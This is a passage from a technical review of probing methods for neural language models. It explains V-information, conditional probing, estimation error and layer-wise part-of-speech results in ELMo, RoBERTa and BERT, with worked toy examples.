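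They recommended full dependency parsing instead, where the probe must find the head of every word in the sentence. In English, the area under the frontier was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27.

*Pareto Probing* also criticises the variational code because its result depends on the prior, and a researcher can choose a prior that favours a particular probe. The online code needs no prior over the weights, but its result depends on the training procedure and the order of the examples.

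### The definition of usable information

Xu and colleagues limited which predictors an observer may use, instead of measuring how complex the predictors are. V is the set of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f in V takes either a representation r or an empty input, written ∅, and returns a probability for every label.

V must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance, which ensures that the observer can always ignore the representation. If some predictor in V gives the probabilities P for some input, V must also contain a predictor that gives P for every input, including ∅. Linear probes meet this condition because setting the weights W to zero leaves softmax(b), and we can choose b to match P.

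The V-entropy of the tag T is the lowest expected log loss that predictors in V can reach without an input, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest they can reach with the representation R:

H_V(T) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](t)]

H_V(T | R) = inf E[−log₂ f[r](t)]

The symbol inf stands for the greatest lower bound over all f in V. It replaces the minimum because a softmax can approach a probability of 1 without reaching it. V-information, or usable information, is the difference:

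I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

V-information is never negative, because optional ignorance lets the observer do at least as well with the representation as without it. Linear probes without the term b don't meet this condition. For example, if 90% of the tokens are nouns and the rest are verbs, and the vectors are unrelated to the tag and symmetric around zero, the best such probe sets its weights to zero. It then gives both tags a probability of one half and has a loss of 1 bit. Predicting the overall shares without the vectors has a loss of only 0.469 bits, so the "information" would be −0.531 bits. With optional ignorance, an input that is independent of the tag has exactly zero V-information.

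V-information describes the best predictor in V, which may not be the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that each have 1 bit of V-information relative to the same family, although one makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time.

For probes that can match any label frequencies through b, H_V(T) is simply the entropy H(T). Researchers therefore estimate V-information as H(T) minus the probe's cross-entropy, the same number that Pimentel and colleagues used as a lower bound on mutual information. What changes is its interpretation. The cross-entropy splits into three parts:

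cross-entropy = H(T | R) + [H_V(T | R) − H(T | R)] + [cross-entropy − H_V(T | R)]

The first bracket is the loss from restricting the predictor to V, and the second is the loss from failing to find the best predictor in V. Both are errors when estimating mutual information, but only the second is an error when estimating V-information, because the first is part of the quantity being measured.

### Mutual information and R² as special cases

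When V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. V then includes the predictor that gives the true probabilities of T for every r, and its expected log loss is H(T | R), the lowest possible. By the same reasoning, the V-entropy of T is H(T). Subtracting H(T | R) from H(T) gives I(T; R).

With another choice of V, the measure becomes the coefficient of determination, R², the share of a variable's variance that a linear regression explains. Suppose the property is a number Y, such as a country's fertility rate. Let every predictor return a normal distribution with variance ½, centred on a linear function of the representation (including a constant term) or, for the empty input, on a constant. Measured with natural logarithms, the loss is the squared error plus a constant that cancels in the subtraction:

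I_V(R → Y) = Var(Y) − lowest mean squared error = Var(Y) × R²

If Y has a variance of 4 and the best linear prediction has a mean squared error of 1, then R² is 0.75 and the V-information is 3 nats.

### Computation can create usable information

Xu and colleagues illustrate the main difference between usable information and mutual information with a message encrypted using RSA. The encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version. Anyone who knows the public key can encrypt a message, but reading it without the private key takes an impractical amount of computation.

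Now let V be a set of practical text classifiers. They can predict the topic from the readable message, but from the encrypted one they do hardly better than guessing. If X is the encrypted message, t is decryption and Y is the topic, then

I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Decryption has created usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information.

The same thing can happen with the toy corpus of "record" (usually a noun), "song" (a noun) and "sing" (a verb). Suppose the representation is one number per word and V contains all linear probes.

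| Numbering | Mutual information (bits) | V-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical: record 0, sing 1, song 2 | 0.594 | 0.02 |
| Reordered: song 0, record 1, sing 2 | 0.594 | 0.594 |

In the reordered version, the share of nouns falls as the word's number rises, so a linear probe can capture the trend with a single weight. In alphabetical order, the word whose share of nouns is zero is in the middle, and a linear probe predicts hardly better than it would with no input. Renumbering the words adds 0.57 bits of usable information but no mutual information.

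The inequality does hold if V contains f(t(·)) for every f in V, because an observer who receives X can then make any prediction that is possible from t(X). Usable information can therefore rise from one layer of a network to the next when the probe is too simple to compute the next layer. This formalizes Alain and Bengio's finding that a linear probe can predict an image's category more easily from deeper layers.

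Xu and colleagues tested this with videos of digits moving by fixed rules. Every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so it can't be used to recover their order. When V was a family of image-predicting neural networks, V-information recovered the order for frames fewer than nine steps apart.

Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on direction, which is why its notation has an arrow. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover them from their product. If V contains only efficient predictors, the primes have a lot of V-information about the product, while the product has very little about the primes.

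### Estimating usable information from a sample

Researchers have to estimate V-information from a finite sample of N examples. Xu and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate differs from the true value by at most

4 × Rad_N(V) + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

B bounds the absolute value of the logarithm of any predicted probability. Rad_N(V) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the log losses of predictors in V can match random plus and minus signs assigned to N examples. A family that can fit random signs can also fit chance patterns in the sample.

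A subset of V can never match the signs better than V itself, so smaller families have tighter bounds. For typical restricted families, the complexity falls in proportion to 1/√N, and four times as much data halves the bound. The set of all functions can fit any noise on distinct inputs, so its bound is useless. This is consistent with the known difficulty of estimating mutual information from high-dimensional vectors. If a family is too small, its V-information is easy to estimate but leaves out most of the relationship.

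The guarantee is weaker for real probes than it looks. A linear probe with unlimited weights can give a label a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so B is infinite unless researchers restrict the weights. The theorem also requires independent examples, and tokens from the same sentence are not independent. Even with B = 5, 10,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.39 bits, which is larger than many of the differences that probing studies report.

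Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, used a similar bound to recommend sample sizes for comparing two probing experiments. Researchers first run a small pilot study, then choose a training set large enough for the error bound to be at most half the difference in accuracy observed in the pilot.

Zhu and colleagues checked the recommendations by simulation, aiming for at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing BERT from a damaged copy of itself on a task about swapped words took 1,024 training examples and 256 test examples. Distinguishing BERT from averaged GloVe vectors in predicting tense took 16,384 training examples and 4,096 test examples. About 65,600 training examples were still too few to distinguish a linear probe from a small MLP on the swapped-words task, and they concluded that the two probes did not really differ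 on it.

The recommended sizes were larger than these, but the theory behind them contains an error. Zhu and colleagues counted the possible linear probes with 769 weights, each stored in 32 bits, as 2³² × 769. Because each weight can vary independently, the correct number is (2³²)⁷⁶⁹. With that number, one recommendation for the damaged BERT would rise from about 22,000 training examples to almost eight million. Only the simulations therefore support the recommended sizes.

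### Learning the mapping or fixing it in advance

Description length reflects how hard it is to learn the mapping from representations to labels. V-information does not, because it uses the best mapping from a set chosen in advance, however hard that mapping is to find. The two measures can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same representation.

V-information by itself doesn't distinguish memorising from generalising. One-hot vectors are the clearest example. A linear probe on them can store the tags of each word separately, so they have as much V-information about part of speech as any non-contextual embedding can. They also have the maximum V-information about Hewitt and Liang's random tags, because each word has only one. Description length does distinguish the two, because each word's tag adds to the length of the message until the probe has learned it.

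The example with the secret bits shows the opposite weakness. Description length ranked the noisy label above or below the raw string depending on the number of examples. V-information doesn't depend on the number of examples, but it does depend on V. The noisy label has 0.531 bits of V-information whether V is the set of all linear probes or the set of all functions. If at least two of the bits are secret, the raw string has no V-information when V is the set of all linear probes, but a full bit when V is the set of all functions.

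Description length is the better measure for someone with few labels who wants to know how quickly a probe will learn. V-information is better for finding out whether a particular kind of predictor could extract the property at all. The two measures differ less in practice, because researchers estimate V-information with probes trained on limited data, and a probe that learns slowly gives too low an estimate.

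Later work has tried to combine the two ideas. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) draws on description length to define information for learners with limited computation. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) summarises the approach as splitting information into structure that such a learner can acquire and a remainder it can't distinguish from noise.

### The choice of V

An obvious objection to V-information is that it depends on the chosen family of probes as well as the representation, so a researcher can raise the score by choosing a larger family or lower it by choosing a smaller one. For example, the alphabetical numbering has 0.02 bits for linear probes but the full 0.594 bits for any family that can treat each number separately.

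Xu and colleagues found that this dependence has practical consequences. Developers sometimes try to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, by training a representation so that a second network cannot predict the attribute from it. On three standard datasets, this worked against the type of network used in training, but other types could still recover the attribute. A claim that a representation "contains no information about gender" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which family of networks could not predict gender from it.

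Xu and colleagues replied that stating the assumptions openly is an advantage. Hewitt and colleagues went further and treated V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. In 2021 they extended the measure to several inputs.

Researchers can test whether a representation encodes information linearly by comparing families of probes. *Pareto Probing* notes that linear probes assume a particular geometry, and cites evidence that BERT often encodes a word's position in the sentence along a spiral. If an MLP extracts much more information than a linear probe when both have plenty of data, part of the encoding is nonlinear.

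The reply is convincing only if researchers choose V before they see the results, or report results for several families. Otherwise they could pick whichever family supports their conclusion. Mutual information and description length also involve a choice, because using mutual information means letting V contain every function, and description length depends on a prior or a training procedure.

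## 2021: conditional probing and its theory

Baselined probing subtracts the baseline's score from the representation's, and can use V-information instead of accuracy as the score. At the EMNLP conference in November 2021, Hewitt and colleagues pointed out that this difference can be negative even when the representation adds useful information. They proposed conditional probing, which gives the probe the baseline and the representation together, and extended V-information to several inputs to explain what the new score measures.

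### A representation of only the ambiguous words

Baselined probing goes wrong when the representation and the baseline contain different information about the property. For example, a corpus might consist of 40% "song", always a noun, 40% "sing", always a verb, and 20% "record", a noun half the time and a verb the other half. Nouns and verbs are equally common, so the uncertainty about the part-of-speech tag is 1 bit.

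The baseline is a single number for each word type: +1 for "song", −1 for "sing" and 0 for "record". The representation is also a single number, which is 0 for every "song" and "sing", +1 for "record" as a noun and −1 for "record" as a verb. It therefore encodes the tag only when the word type does not determine it.

With a large enough weight, a linear probe can get as close to certainty as we like for the inputs +1 and −1. The weight has no effect for the input 0, and the probe does best by giving each tag a probability of ½, for a cross-entropy of 1 bit. The table shows the lowest cross-entropy, in bits, that a linear probe can approach.

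| Input to the probe | "song" (40%) | "sing" (40%) | "record" (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Representation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With both inputs, the probe can give them equal weights. Their sum is +1 for every noun and −1 for every verb, so no uncertainty remains. The two scores are

baselined: 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits

conditional: 0.2 − 0 = +0.2 bits

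Baselined probing ranks the representation far below the baseline, even though the representation supplies exactly what the baseline lacks. Hewitt shows the same problem using accuracy as the metric, with a sentence in which "record" is both a noun and a verb. A probe on the baseline tags 75% of the words correctly and a probe on the representation tags 25%, so the baselined score is −50 points. A probe on both inputs tags 100% correctly, so the conditional score is +25 points.

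The baselined score can't distinguish this representation from one that adds nothing to the word type. Suppose a second representation is 0 for every "record" and for three quarters of the other tokens, and gives the tag as +1 or −1 for the remaining quarter of "song" and "sing". It also encodes the tag of 20% of all tokens, so its baselined score is again −0.6 bits. But the word type already determines the tag of all those tokens, so the conditional score is 0. Distinguishing the two representations requires a probe that receives the word type and the representation together, because separate probes can't show which tokens each input covers.

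### The procedure

Conditional probing needs only a small change to an ordinary probing experiment.

1. The researchers choose a baseline B and a probe family. Hewitt and colleagues advise choosing the family for reasons outside the theory.
2. For each token, they join the baseline vector and the representation into one longer vector, [B; R], and train a probe on it.
3. They train a second probe from the same family on [B; 0], in which zeros take the place of the representation.
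4. They measure both probes on held-out text and subtract.

The conditional score is therefore

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

If Perf is the negative cross-entropy, the score estimates usable information in bits. Perf can also be accuracy, but then the theory below doesn't apply.

The zeros keep the two probes the same size. With two 768-dimensional vectors as input and 17 tags, a linear probe has 26,129 parameters, but half of the second probe's weights multiply zeros and have no effect. Any other constant would work equally well, as would a smaller probe trained on B alone.

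Unlike baselined probing, conditional probing can change the ranking of a network's layers, because each layer has to supply only what the baseline lacks, and layers differ in how much of the baseline's information they preserve. Conditioning on the word type therefore addresses Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity distorts comparisons between layers. In ELMo and RoBERTa, it showed that usable part-of-speech information lasts into deeper layers than baselined scores had suggested.

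Conditional probing also removes the credit a representation gets for making labels easy to memorise, which a control task exposes. If the probe can look up each word's random label from the baseline, no representation can further reduce the uncertainty about that label. The conditional score on the control task is then zero, however easy the representation makes memorising.

### Usable information with several inputs

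Xu and colleagues defined V-information for one input, which the observer either has or lacks. Conditional probing needs a definition for an observer who has the baseline and may or may not have the representation. In Hewitt and colleagues' version, every predictor f in V takes all the inputs, here a baseline value b and a representation r, and returns a probability for each label. A constant a, such as the zero vector, replaces any input the observer doesn't know.

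Optional ignorance takes a new form. For every f in V and every constant a, V must also contain a predictor f′ that ignores the representation and always behaves as f does when it receives a:

f′[b, r] = f[b, a] for all b and r

The same must hold for every other way of dividing the inputs into known and unknown. Linear probes meet this condition. To build f′, we compute what the weights on the representation contribute when the representation equals a, add that to the constant terms, and set those weights to zero. The same change can be made in the first layer of an MLP probe.

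(The formula printed in the paper is looser, because it lets f′ differ from one value of b to the next. A family could satisfy that formula and still give negative information. The proof needs the version above, which matches the paper's explanation in words.)

With Y for the property, the V-entropies with and without the representation are

H_V(Y | B) = inf E[−log₂ f[b, a](y)]

H_V(Y | B, R) = inf E[−log₂ f[b, r](y)]

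The choice of a makes no difference to the first of these, because of optional ignorance. Conditional V-information is the reduction in V-entropy from learning the representation:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

In the example, the baseline removes 0.8 of the 1 bit of uncertainty, and the representation removes the remaining 0.2. The two reductions always add up to the total reduction, because the second is measured from the V-entropy left after the first.

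For a numeric property Y, conditional V-information reduces to a difference in R², just as the single-input measure reduces to R². *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that dividing conditional V-information by the variance of Y gives R² with both inputs minus R² with the baseline alone.

### Why the null input had to go

Xu and colleagues represented a missing input by a special value, ∅, that no real input can take. Hewitt and colleagues found this awkward even for one input, because a probe is a function of vectors and has no natural output for ∅. With several inputs, the definition also has to state what the predictors must be able to do for each set of missing inputs, and the number of sets grows from four with two inputs to 1,024 with ten. A constant placeholder avoids this because one rule covers every combination of known and unknown inputs.

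For a single input, the two definitions are equivalent. Hewitt and colleagues show how to convert any family of either kind into one of the other kind with the same V-entropies. To convert from the older definition to the newer, for instance, they replace each predictor f with two predictors. One matches f on real inputs, and the other always returns f's output on ∅.

The null input still works if only one input can be missing. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses it to measure how much a description of a rater helps to predict that person's ratings. The predictor always receives the item being rated, and only the description can be replaced by ∅, so there are just two cases to define. *RORA* (2024), a method for evaluating written explanations, uses the multivariable definition instead.

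### Why the exact score cannot be negative

As with a single input, the score can't be negative because the observer can always ignore the representation. The proof has three steps.

1. Take any predictor f in V and give it the baseline and the placeholder. Its expected loss is E[−log₂ f[b, a](y)].
2. By optional ignorance, V contains an f′ with f′[b, r] = f[b, a] for every r. Given the real representation, f′ makes the same predictions as f made with the placeholder and has the same expected loss.
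3. The lowest loss that V can reach with the representation is therefore no higher than the loss of f. This is true of every f, so H_V(Y | B, R) ≤ H_V(Y | B), and the difference between them is at least zero.

The proof fails for probe families that cannot ignore an input. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an MLP whose first layer keeps its random starting weights and mixes the two inputs irreversibly. The simplest case is a linear probe that receives the sum b + r rather than both numbers separately. Let b be +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, with both equally common, and let r be +1 or −1 at random. With r replaced by 0, the probe predicts perfectly. With the real r, the sum is 0 half of the time, and nouns and verbs are then equally likely, so the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits. The measured information from adding r would be −0.5 bits. Researchers should therefore concatenate the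 two vectors and train all the weights.

Hewitt and colleagues also prove that the score is zero if the representation is independent of the baseline and the property taken together. For any fixed r, the predictor f[b, r] does no better than the best predictor that ignores r, and averaging over r doesn't change that. Independence from the property alone is not enough, because a representation that is useless by itself can still be informative when combined with the baseline.

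### What separates the two scores

The exact baselined score is I_V(R → Y) − I_V(B → Y). The V-entropy of Y cancels, which leaves H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R). Subtracting this from the conditional score gives

conditional − baselined

= [H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)] − [H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R)]

= H_V(Y | R) − H_V(Y | B, R)

= I_V(B → Y | R)

The difference between the two scores is the information the baseline adds for an observer who already has the representation. By the proof above, it is never negative, so the exact conditional score is always at least as high as the other. In the example, the baseline adds 0.8 bits, the difference between −0.6 and +0.2. Garg derives the same relation for R² and describes the difference as information that the baseline carries and the representation has discarded.

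The baselined score is thus a difference between two conditional ones:

baselined = I_V(R → Y | B) − I_V(B → Y | R)

A baselined score of zero can mean that neither input adds anything to the other, or that both add equally large amounts. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use a stricter test than equal probe scores. They count two representations as functionally similar for a task only if both conditional terms are zero.

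If mutual information replaces V-information, the two scores agree whenever the baseline is a function of the representation, because an observer with unlimited computation can work out the baseline from the representation. The gain of Pimentel and colleagues uses such a baseline.

A linear probe may be unable to decode information that a representation contains. Suppose the baseline is one bit that gives the tag directly, 0 for a noun and 1 for a verb. The representation stores the same information as two bits that are equal for nouns and different for verbs. Nouns and verbs are equally common, and so are the two bit pairs that encode each. The table compares the scores in bits.

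| Measure | Baseline alone | Representation alone | Baselined score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| V-information, linear probes | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

For linear probes, the baselined score falls to −1 because the word's usual tag has become hard to extract, while the conditional score correctly shows that the representation adds nothing new. Something similar may happen in the deep layers of a real network, where the vector still identifies the word in principle but a linear probe can no longer recover it well.

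The two kinds of score can also differ under mutual information when the representation has actually lost information about the baseline. In the example with "song", "sing" and "record", the scores are −0.6 and +0.2 bits under mutual information, the same as under V-information, because a representation of 0 could belong to either "song" or "sing".

### New to the probe, but not new

The score excludes only what the probe family can extract from the baseline, although the name "conditional" suggests that it excludes everything the baseline contains. The next case follows from the definitions but is not an example in the paper.

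Suppose the baseline is two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The property Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same, and the representation is Y itself. A linear probe on the baseline alone does no better than guessing, so it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Y. With the representation added, it leaves none. The conditional score is therefore 1 bit, even though the representation can be computed from the baseline.

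If V contains MLP probes, the baseline alone is enough, and the conditional score is 0.

Hewitt and colleagues would accept the linear result, because they want to measure the useful work that a network does, and this network has turned a difficult pattern into an easy one. But the result is misleading if someone takes it as evidence of information from elsewhere, such as the context. Non-contextual embeddings have a few hundred dimensions and a vocabulary has many thousands of word types, so a linear probe cannot in general assign each type its own probabilities. Part of a layer's conditional score may therefore come from representing the words themselves in a way that is easier for a linear probe to use.

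The two numberings of "record", "sing" and "song" in the earlier V-information example show how large this effect can be. If the alphabetical numbering is the baseline and the reordered one is the representation, the conditional score is 0.57 bits, even though no context is involved.

A stronger baseline, such as one-hot vectors, reduces the problem, though a probe on one-hot vectors learns nothing about words missing from its training data. Researchers can also repeat the experiment with an MLP. If the score falls sharply, some of the linear probe's score probably came from information already in the baseline.

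### Information that exists only in combination

The second derivation reverses the roles. Let the baseline be one random bit and the representation another, and let Y be their exclusive-or. Neither bit alone carries any information about Y, but together they determine it. For instance, the baseline might list one of two possible tags for a word, while the representation records only whether this token has the listed tag or the other one.

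| Property and inputs | Linear probes | MLP probes | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y is the exclusive-or of two baseline bits, and R = Y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y is the exclusive-or of B and R | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Linear probes can't extract any of this information, because they add the contributions of the two inputs, so the effect of one can't depend on the other. A conditional score of zero from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the representation adds nothing to the baseline.

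The table also shows that the conditional score can rise or fall as the family grows. A larger family never raises either V-entropy, but the score is the difference between them. For a single input, the V-information of a linear probe can't exceed the mutual information, but the conditional version has no such limit. It is 1 bit too high in the first row and 1 bit too low in the second.

*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls the exclusive-or the canonical example of synergy, information that two inputs hold only together. In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) divide the information that two inputs hold about a variable into shared information, information unique to each input, and synergistic information. The conditional mutual information of the representation is the sum of its unique information and the synergistic information.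 A positive score can come from either or both, so it is safer to say that a representation "adds 1 bit to the baseline" than that it "contains 1 bit the baseline lacks". In the second row of the table, for example, the representation alone contains no information about Y.

Even in the opening example, the representation's whole contribution of 0.2 bits is synergistic under this division. Bertschinger and colleagues say that one input has unique information relative to another if seeing only the first is better for some decision than seeing only the second. The baseline reveals the tag for 80% of tokens and the representation for 20%. Someone who sees only the baseline could match someone who sees only the representation at any decision by ignoring three quarters of the tags the baseline reveals, so the representation has no unique information by this definition. Their measure of unique information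 depends only on how each input relates to the property separately, as the baselined score does.

Some choices of V contain no predictor that combines the two representations. Almudévar and Ortega connect conditional V-information to model stitching, in which researchers train a map from one network's representation into the later layers of another and compare the resulting predictions with the second network's own. They prove that any extra loss after stitching equals a conditional V-information. In the family they use, every predictor takes either one representation or the other as input. The conditional V-information can therefore be positive when the second representation is better than the first, but it doesn't measure any gain from using the two together, so it would be 0 bits for the exclusive-or of B and R.

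### How high the score can go

A conditional score can't exceed H_V(Y | B), the uncertainty that the baseline leaves. A score of 0.2 bits is therefore the maximum in the opening example, but it would be a poor result for a property on which the baseline left 2 bits. Reporting H_V(Y | B) next to the score lets readers tell these cases apart.

The maximum may still be out of reach if even the complete input doesn't determine the property. Garg criticises conditional probing for not estimating this ceiling, which is how well the full input can predict the property. The main evidence comes from small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much the true effects vary between them. The baseline was each study's reported sampling variance, and the property was the logarithm of the studies'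 total precision.

When Garg tested the largest network on data in which sampling error dominated, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The gain fell because the new data contained less information about the property, not because the representation had become worse. The distance between the baseline's score and the ceiling fell from 0.62 to 0.33, and the representation's share of that distance stayed at 0.95.

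The share of 0.95 depends on a ceiling that Garg estimated with a linear probe. The exact ceiling is also known for this artificial task, and it is higher than the linear estimate (0.82 versus 0.63 on the original data). Measured against the exact ceilings, the share is about 0.72 before the change and 0.84 after it. The share doesn't fall under either calculation, so Garg's conclusion holds, but a share of 0.95 doesn't mean that the representation had captured nearly everything in the data.

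The criticism matters most for comparisons between datasets or properties. All the layers of one network have the same input, and on the same data they have the same baseline and ceiling. Dividing each layer's score by the difference between the ceiling and the baseline would therefore rescale the scores without changing their order.

### Estimation error

The guarantees above concern the best predictors in V, not the probes that researchers actually train. If the error of a probe is its measured cross-entropy minus the V-entropy for its input, then

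estimated score = I_V(R → Y | B) + error on B − error on [B; R]

The errors partly cancel, but the probe on both inputs uses more weights and is more likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. The estimate can therefore be too low, or even negative. Optional ignorance guarantees that the family contains a probe that ignores an unhelpful representation, but training may not find it.

Some of Hewitt and colleagues' results violate the theory slightly. The exact conditional score can't be lower than the baselined score, but for sentiment (whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion), ELMo's first contextual layer had a conditional score of 0.17 bits and a baselined score of 0.18. In RoBERTa's fourth layer, adding the baseline raised the cross-entropy for sentiment from 0.545 to 0.549 bits. Such an increase occurred in only two of the 60 comparisons across twelve layers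 and five properties.

The paper's tables also include a probe on RoBERTa's baseline joined to a copy of itself. The copy can't add information for a linear probe, so any change must be error. The cross-entropy moved from 0.643 to 0.639 bits for sentiment and from 0.344 to 0.345 for fine-grained parts of speech, so differences of a few thousandths of a bit between layers are too small to interpret. The true margin of error is probably wider, since this comparison doesn't capture the error from testing on a limited set of sentences.

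Garg reports a conditional gain of −0.001 in accuracy for Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. The probe predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, and the baseline recorded where the players had placed discs but not which discs had since changed colour. The representation probably added nothing to the baseline that a linear probe could use.

*When Does Text Inform?* (2026) estimates how much text adds to a numerical series for forecasting, using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. It describes the estimate as reliable in small samples, even with nearly as many features as examples, because the penalty keeps the regression well-conditioned. The penalty does stabilise the weights, but it can also shrink real effects, so the estimate may be too low.

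### Conditioning with description length

Hewitt and colleagues note that researchers can combine conditioning with other ways of scoring a probe, including Voita and Titov's description length. With description length, Alice and Bob would both have the baseline, and the score would be how many fewer bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels when both also have the representation.

Hewitt and colleagues didn't test conditional probing with description length, and one property of the conditional score would not carry over. A probe needs examples to learn that an input is useless, and description length includes the extra bits used while it learns. In the earlier eight-token example, the online code used 4.83 bits for the labels when each class had its own input value and 6.34 bits when each word did.

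If the first input is the baseline and the second is the representation, the two together have a different value for each word, so the simple counting probe in that example again needs 6.34 bits. The conditional saving is −1.5 bits, although the representation removes no information. This is a fair result for someone with only eight labels, because the extra input would make the probe learn more slowly. But the saving doesn't measure what the best predictor could extract, which conditional V-information was designed to measure.

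## 2021: part-of-speech information across the layers of ELMo and RoBERTa

Probes often predict part of speech less well from a network's deeper layers. Hewitt and Liang's 2019 selectivity results raised the question of whether those layers hold less information about part of speech or only make the word itself harder to identify. Hewitt and colleagues first applied conditional probing to this question. When the probe also received the word's input embedding, the deeper layers of ELMo and RoBERTa lost much of their disadvantage on part of speech, less of it on dependency labels, and little or none on named entities and sentiment.

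### Five properties and one baseline

The experiment covered five properties of English text. Four belong to single words: coarse part of speech, fine part of speech, dependency label, and named entity, which marks names such as those of people, places and organisations. The fifth, sentiment, belongs to a whole sentence. The word-level labels came from OntoNotes v5, a large annotated corpus, and the sentiment labels from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. OntoNotes marks phrases instead of dependencies, so Hewitt and colleagues used a program to convert its trees to dependencies, and the dependency probe learned to predict that program's output.

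Every probe was linear, and the sentiment probe received the average of the sentence's word vectors. The baseline was the network's input layer. The scores are differences in cross-entropy, in bits, on the development sets. Hewitt and colleagues halved the learning rate after each pass through the training data that did not lower the validation loss. If they measured that loss on the same development sets, as Hewitt and Liang had done, the cross-entropies are probably slightly too low. The differences should be less affected, because the baseline's probe had the same advantage.

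### How much of ELMo's drop disappears

ELMo has only two contextual layers, so the drop in score from the first to the second summarizes the trend for each property.

| Property | Baselined: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Drop | Conditional: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
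| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Conditioning removes half of the drop for coarse part of speech, three quarters of it for fine part of speech and 28% of it for dependency labels. Rounding alone can put each score off by up to 0.005 bits, so the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 80% for coarse part of speech, from 33% to 100% for fine part of speech and from 18% to 37% for dependency labels.

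Conditioning lowers the sentiment score at layer 1 by 0.01 bits, which only estimation error can explain. The remaining drop of 0.01 bits for fine part of speech is therefore too small to interpret, and so are both drops for named entities. The error may be larger for sentiment than for the other properties, since a whole sentence counts as a single test example. The table gives one value for each layer and property, without a margin of error, so readers can't tell how much a second training run would have changed it.

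The gap between a layer's two scores is what the input embedding adds to the layer. It grows from 0.01 bits at the first layer to 0.04 at the second for fine part of speech, and from 0.01 to 0.06 for dependency labels. Some of the word's own information is evidently harder for a linear probe to extract from the second layer than from the first, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. In bits, the gap is largest for dependency labels, but the paper's introduction describes part of speech as the only property whose trend across layers changes.

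In earlier measurements for part of speech, the second layer ranked higher on selectivity, while the first ranked higher on accuracy and description length. The first layer's conditional score is only slightly higher than the second's. For dependency labels, the first layer keeps a clear lead of 0.13 bits, and the input embedding does not account for it.

### RoBERTa's later layers

Hewitt and colleagues plotted both scores for each of RoBERTa's twelve contextual layers. The baselined score for part of speech decays in the later layers, but the conditional score persists much deeper into the network. The lost information is therefore mainly information that the input layer already supplied. For dependency labels, conditioning shrinks the differences between layers but doesn't eliminate them. It hardly changes the curves for named entities and sentiment.

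These results only partly answer the question about word identity, because a linear probe may not extract the word's full identity from the input embedding. They also apply only when the probe is given the embedding together with the deep layer. For training a tagger on a single layer's vectors, that layer's raw score is still the relevant measure.

The experiment used linear probes on English text and tested two networks that were already a few years old in 2021. It left open whether the pattern would appear in other languages or with other probe families.

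### Seven languages and a stricter question

In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) filled several of these gaps. They probed seven BERT models, each trained on one language: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. Their probe was an MLP with 64 hidden units, trained on data from 1,000 sentences per language. They measured accuracy instead of bits and averaged it over ten random seeds.

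For part of speech, they scored tokens where the word has its most frequent tag separately from tokens where it has a rarer one. They also trained probes to find a word's head in the dependency tree and the head of that head. The table gives the layer with the highest score, averaged over the seven models.

| Property | Subtracting the input layer | Conditioning on the input layer | Conditioning on the previous layer |
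|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, usual tag | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| Part of speech, rarer tag | 6.1 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Head | 6.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Head of the head | 6.7 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

The first two columns support the 2021 finding. Conditioning on the input layer moved the peak for usual tags deeper in six of the seven models, and the peak for rarer tags deeper in five. In English, the peak for usual tags moved from layer 4 to layer 10, and the peak for rarer tags from layer 7 to layer 8. The peaks for syntactic heads moved much less, which fits the smaller correction for dependency labels in ELMo.

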